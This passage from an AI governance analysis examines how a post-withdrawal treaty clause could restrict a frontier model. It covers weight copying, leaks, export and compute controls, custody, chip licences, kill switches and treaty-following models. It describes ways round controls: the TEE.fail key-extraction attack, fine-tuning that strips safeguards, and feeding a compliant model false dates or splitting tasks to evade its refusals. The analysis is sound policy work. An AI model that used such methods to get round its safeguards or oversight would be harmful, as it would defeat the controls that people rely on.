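A workable compromise would base the restriction on who did the training. The clause could forbid State A, and companies under its jurisdiction, from training on the answers of any covered student, no matter how many generations separate it from Model M. It would not restrict models that foreign developers trained independently. As with derivatives, State A should not be able to avoid the rule by having a foreign company train a model and then acquiring it.

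The remaining parties would find it very hard to prove a breach beyond the first generation of students. Rawat and colleagues left distillation in several stages to future work, and Chen and Du tested only students that had learned directly from the teacher. For a student distilled from another student, the treaty body would have to rely on training records, contracts and witnesses.

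## Why copied weights escape, and which controls could still reach them

Copying Model M is much quicker than distilling it. At one byte per weight, its trillion weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. A link of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data centre, carries 10<sup>10</sup> bits every second, so the transfer takes

(8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> = 800 seconds

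or about 13 minutes. At two bytes per weight it takes 27 minutes. A fast home connection of 1 gigabit per second would need a little over two hours for the smaller file.

Copying Model M also costs far less than training it. Training took roughly 27 million chip-hours if State A used H100s at 40% of their peak speed, which comes to about $80 million at $3 per chip-hour. A drive that can hold the copy costs a few hundred dollars at most.

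A data centre can slow a thief down by limiting outgoing traffic. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing 1 terabyte would take 100 days. But State A sets the limit in its own data centres, so the limit protects Model M from outsiders without restraining State A.

### Why State A could not prove deletion

Inspectors can confirm that State A has wiped one particular drive. They bring enough random data to fill it, State A writes the data to the drive, and the inspectors read all of it back. If every byte matches, and the inspectors know the drive's true capacity, the drive has no room left for Model M.

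Inspectors could not search every drive in the country. If State A's data centres have a million terabytes of storage, Model M would take up a millionth of it, and another copy could be on a drive in somebody's desk. Encryption makes the search harder because an encrypted copy looks like random data. The key can be 32 bytes long, which is short enough to write on a card.

This is also a problem for an honest State A. Even if it deletes every copy it knows about, it can't prove that none remain, and its ministers may not be sure themselves, since an engineer could have kept a copy without telling them. If the remaining parties required proof of deletion before resuming chip exports, State A could never satisfy them. They would have to accept weaker evidence, such as access logs and interviews with staff, which a state that had kept a copy could also supply.

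### After a leak

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan as a torrent, so everyone who downloaded the file also helped to distribute it. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this didn't remove the copies on private computers, and developers kept building new models from them.

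Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access leaked Miqu-70B, the model that Zhu and colleagues traced to Llama 2. If State A had sold Model M to ten companies before leaving the treaty, any of their engineers could leak it in the same way.

Provenance tests might then identify hundreds of Model M's descendants, but the treaty would give the remaining parties no claim against most of the people running them. The clause would still bind State A, which could become the only country barred from using a model that everyone else can download. That would be a fair penalty if State A had published the weights, but an absurd one if a thief had. The independent panel that could end the restriction early should be able to consider who published the weights.

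### China's draft export controls

China has come closer than any other major AI power to controlling the export of weights, but its rules are not final. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (商务部) and the science ministry announced a consultation on 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December.

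Until they do, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, naming the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. They must also register deals already under way. A treaty body would want much the same information about Model M during the notice period.

*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. Model M, with 1 trillion parameters, would need a licence only if it met one of the other tests.

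A model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The Business Times reports that the company claims a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. A treaty that restricted models by size would encourage State A to build smaller ones.

The draft's exemptions, for public technology and for access through a programming interface, matter more for a post-exit clause. Interface access isn't an export because, as the ministry's spokesperson explained, the test is whether the technology itself leaves China. State A could comply with such a rule while customers abroad used the interface to distill Model M.

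Early signs suggest that China will keep allowing open releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

An export control also restrains companies, but the government that wrote it can grant whatever licences it likes. State A could pass a law as strict as China's draft and then license its own arms exporter to sell Model M. The treaty would have to specify which licences State A may not grant.

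### How fast the advantage fades

Keeping Model M secret matters less once anyone can download an equally good model. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Leading Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so six months is also a rough estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. As of December 2026, the lag is still a matter of months.

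Suppose Model M was the best model in the world when State A finished training it in year three. If downloadable models lag the best ones by six months to a year, people could download an equivalent by year four. State A did not give notice of withdrawal until year five, when a ban on transferring Model M would protect almost nothing.

If the treaty limited training by its members, and they kept chips from non-members, open-weight models would improve more slowly and Model M might stay ahead for years. The restriction is therefore most useful when the rest of the treaty is working, and does very little if State A leaves because the treaty is collapsing.

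A model that State A trained on secret military records could remain dangerous long after open-weight models had overtaken it in general abilities such as programming or law. China's draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, whatever their size. A treaty could likewise set a later end date for restrictions on such models.

For ordinary models, the Chinese ministry promises to take technologies off its list once they are no longer advanced. If a treaty used a comparison between Model M and published models to decide when the restriction ends, it could require that comparison every year and name the tests in advance.

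### What outsiders could see

A popular public service is hard to hide. Suppose 10 million people use Model M and it writes 10,000 tokens a day for each of them. At 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token, this takes 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day, which would require almost 12,000 H100s running at 20% of their peak speed. The chips alone would need about 8 megawatts, and the complete servers about 15. Other governments could see the chatbot online, and they could also find the data centre from its power supply, cooling equipment and chip purchases.

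A ministry with a few hundred analysts could run Model M on two eight-chip servers. Their 16 H100s can hold the weights at one byte per weight, with about a fifth of the memory to spare. Together, the servers would draw about 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

Further training would be undetectable or hard to distinguish from ordinary use, depending on its scale. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes days on the same 16 chips. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would keep 16,000 chips busy for about 18 days at 40% of their peak speed, but from outside the building it would look much like running a popular chatbot. Training draws power more evenly through the day and night than a chatbot does, because fewer people use the chatbot at night. State A could obscure this difference by doing both in the same data centre.

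| What State A does | Restriction it breaches | What outsiders could notice | Whether State A can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Sharing | The file itself, within hours | No |
| Sells the weights privately | Sharing | Little, unless a buyer or informant talks | Only if the buyer cooperates |
| Offers a large public service | Deployment | The service and its data centre | Yes, by switching it off |
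| Fine-tunes on 16 chips | Further training | Almost nothing | Yes, but nobody could confirm it |
| Runs the model inside a ministry | Deployment | Almost nothing | Yes, but nobody could confirm it |

Outsiders would notice publication of the weights fastest, but by then they could only punish State A, so the threat of punishment has to deter it beforehand. A ban on large public services is easier to enforce, because the remaining parties can see a breach, put pressure on State A and then see whether the service has stopped. A ban on secret military use is harder to enforce, because they can't readily see a breach or tell whether it has stopped.

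### Custody outside State A

A treaty could avoid hidden copies by ensuring that State A never holds a complete copy. In the simplest arrangement, State A trains Model M in a data centre in State C, a country that both sides trust, and State A's ministries and companies use the model over the internet. If State A gives notice of withdrawal, State C can cut off its army and leave its hospitals connected.

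Controls against copying the weights have to be in place before training starts, because a training program saves copies at regular intervals and an engineer who can reach one can take it home. State A's own engineers would write much of the program's code, so State C would also have to check that code for instructions that send the weights elsewhere.

AI companies host models for distant customers every day, so this requires no new technology, but no government seems to have accepted these terms for its most important models. State A would worry that State C might read its ministries' questions, or cut its hospitals off from the model during an unrelated dispute. Its easiest response would be to put a modest model in State C and train a better one at home.

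Joint custody would reduce that dependence. State A could hold the first half of Model M's layers and State B the second half, so that neither could run the model alone. For each token, State A's computers would send State B a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes at two bytes each, and wait for the result. The amount of data is manageable, but the delay would slow the model. If the round trip took a tenth of a second, Model M couldn't write more than ten tokens a second in any one conversation. Petals, a research project, has shown that the basic method works by running open-weight models in a similar way across volunteers' computers since 2022.

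Joint custody also becomes less secure the more Model M is used. State A would see every input it sent to State B's layers and every output that came back. With enough of these pairs, it could train replacements for the missing layers, which is distillation applied to half a model. State B could limit the traffic, but this would make Model M less useful.

### Weights locked to approved chips

Under another approach, State A would keep the servers but have only an encrypted copy of the weights. Each approved chip contains a secret key that its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Before the chip can run Model M, it uses this key to sign a report on its hardware and software, which it sends to the treaty body. If the treaty body accepts the report, it sends back a decryption key, which might last for a day, to unlock the weights inside the chip's protected memory. Once State A leaves, the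 treaty body stops sending decryption keys.

Part of this is already sold commercially. Nvidia's H100 supports "confidential computing", which is meant to stop a data centre's owner from reading the data that customers process on rented chips. The treaty would also have to protect the weights during training, since State A could otherwise save an unencrypted copy before the locks were in place.

But State A would own the building and the machines, and chipmakers offer much weaker protection against someone who can take a server apart. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors by reading the signals travelling to and from memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. With the stolen keys, they could also fake the reports that Nvidia's system relies on. A government could spend far more,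 and a single success would give it a permanent, unencrypted copy of the weights.

Better hardware might resist attack for longer. But until someone shows that it can withstand a well-funded government working in its own laboratory, the remaining parties should treat encrypted weights only as a way to delay State A.

### Chips with expiring licences

The treaty could restrict the chips instead of the weights. Each chip would run only with a current licence, a short file that contains the chip's serial number and either an expiry date or a limit on computation. The treaty body would sign the file with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature before each job. After the last licence ran out, these chips could not run any copy of Model M, even a hidden one.

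How long each licence lasts makes a large difference. If State A has 16,000 H100s and renews all their licences for 90 days just before it leaves, it can still perform

16,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

at 40% of peak speed. That is enough to train a second Model M from scratch. With one-week licences, the total falls to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The treaty body could issue longer licences in normal times and move to weekly ones when a state gives notice.

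Phones and games consoles already block software that lacks the manufacturer's signature, so the components of a licence check exist. But AI chips on sale today don't need a licence from a treaty body to run, and a member that joined with ordinary chips would keep them unless it had to hand them over. Sixteen unlicensed chips would be enough to run Model M. State A could set them aside before joining, smuggle them in later, or try to disable the licence check on a few newer chips.

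The remaining parties would therefore get some control over large services and training runs, but hardly any over a secret military project. State A's whole AI industry would also depend on whoever signs the licences, so State A would probably ask for a signing body that no single rival could control.

### Mutual kill switches

A kill switch would let one government immediately shut down another's data centres. In one possible design, a sealed controller in the building's power supply cuts the power when it receives a coded signal from abroad. In another, the controller cuts the power when a regular "all well" signal stops, so State A couldn't keep the power on by unplugging the network cable.

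The switches have to go into every large data centre while State A is a member, and inspectors have to check them often. After leaving, State A could shut the inspectors out and rewire the data centres. That might take days, and the other governments would at least learn from the missing signal that something was wrong.

Making the switches mutual creates another problem when a state leaves. State B accepts a switch in its data centres because it holds one over State A's. When State A leaves, State B won't want a former member to keep a switch over its data centres, and State A will demand that State B give up its switch too. If both states remove the switches, the remaining parties lose this control just when they need it.

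An off switch is the least developed of these ideas, and Scher and colleagues left it out of their draft. A hacker or a false alarm could turn off computers that hospitals depend on, and in a crisis each government would be tempted to use its switch before the other did.

### Cutting off chips and cloud services

Governments already control who can buy AI chips, and since November 2026 the United States has also tried to control who can use them remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says its new rule should stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

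According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 H100s, according to 陳 (2026), *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters report.

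Two features of the rule would be useful in a treaty. It counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so a customer can't stay under the limit by renting 500 chips in each of several places. It also covers later changes of use. If a company in State C bought chips in year two for its own customers and wanted to rent them to State A's ministry in year six, it would need a new licence under a similar rule, even if it had bought the chips from somebody else.

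The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also formally removed entry 4E091, the American export control on model weights. The US government no longer controls the export of weights but has extended its control over the computers that train and run them.

Moonshot AI's experience is some early evidence of how much leverage this gives. The company rents its computing power and prefers overseas suppliers, according to 陳. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the gap between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if Moonshot loses its overseas capacity, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips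 in Indonesia.

These are forecasts from unnamed people about a rule that was a week old. The same report says Moonshot is finding it harder to distil Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which could also slow it. The company is already adapting by renting more capacity in Europe, planning talks about training on Chinese chips, and distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Still, a six-month delay is plausible for a company that depends on rented American chips, and it would be substantial because open models lag closed ones by only months.

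The rule can't affect Kimi K3, which Moonshot already has, and the same would be true of Model M. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to repeat Model M's training, so a limit at that level would make it much harder for State A to build a replacement abroad. But those 750 chips could fine-tune the existing Model M on a billion tokens in an afternoon, or run 46 copies of it at once.

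To restrict the use of Model M, the limit would have to be below 16 chips. Cloud companies would then have to investigate many ordinary business customers, and State A could still use chips at home. Other governments couldn't take those chips away unless State A obeyed a Security Council order or they attacked under something like the MIRI draft's Protective Actions.

Cutting off supply needs less preparation than any of the hardware schemes. The remaining parties need export laws that allow it, records of who rents what, and an agreement to act together, because a single large supplier that keeps selling can undo the restriction. They also need to keep the restriction in place. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved some US chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. In May, BIS's *Guidance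 Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stressed that Chinese firms' foreign branches need licences too, and in November the United States tightened the rules again. If restrictions change this often, State A might reasonably expect to wait them out.

### Models trained to follow the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the restriction into the model. It covers governments' use of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for work such as logistics or intelligence analysis. A treaty-following agent would generally obey its government but refuse any action that breached a particular treaty. The hope is that states could then trust one another with less intrusive monitoring, because the agents would apply the treaty themselves.

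AI companies already train their models to follow written principles, and Model M could be trained to follow the survival clause in the same way. If the clause banned military use after exit and a general asked Model M to plan an operation in year six, the model would decline.

Model M would first have to detect that State A had left. A model has no independent access to the date or the news, and State A controls its inputs. The general's staff could tell it that it was year four and that the treaty was still in force. They could also divide the operation into small, harmless-looking tasks, such as estimating fuel and road distances. The treaty body could require a signed certificate before Model M did sensitive work, but other software would have to check the signature, and State A could rewrite that software.

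Further training is a more serious threat. If State A holds the weights, it can fine-tune Model M on examples in which the model complies with requests it used to refuse. A thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each make a million tokens, and training on them takes

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP

At the speed Scher and colleagues estimate, 16 H100s could do this in about six minutes. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Treaty-following behaviour that comes from the same kind of training as those safeguards would probably be about as easy to remove.

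Developers might find ways to make the behaviour harder to train away, but State A could try in private as often as it liked and would need to succeed only once. It could also train a new model on Model M's outputs for the tasks Model M still performed, without training the new model to follow the treaty.

*Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that technical obstacles remain, and its argument is stronger for agents whose weights the government does not control. If State C held Model M, State A could send it requests but could not retrain it. State C could also tell the model truthfully when State A had left the treaty. Treaty-following would then make custody more useful, because State C could enforce the clause without reading every request.

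The restriction might also help inside State A. A government that meant to keep its promise could give its ministries and companies only the treaty-following version and keep the weights in one secure place. An ambitious general would then have to get hold of the weights before misusing Model M, and retraining them would breach the ban on further training. This works only if State A's leaders want the restriction to hold. The article leaves private companies' agents for later work, so if a company owned Model M, State A would have to impose the same duty through its own law.
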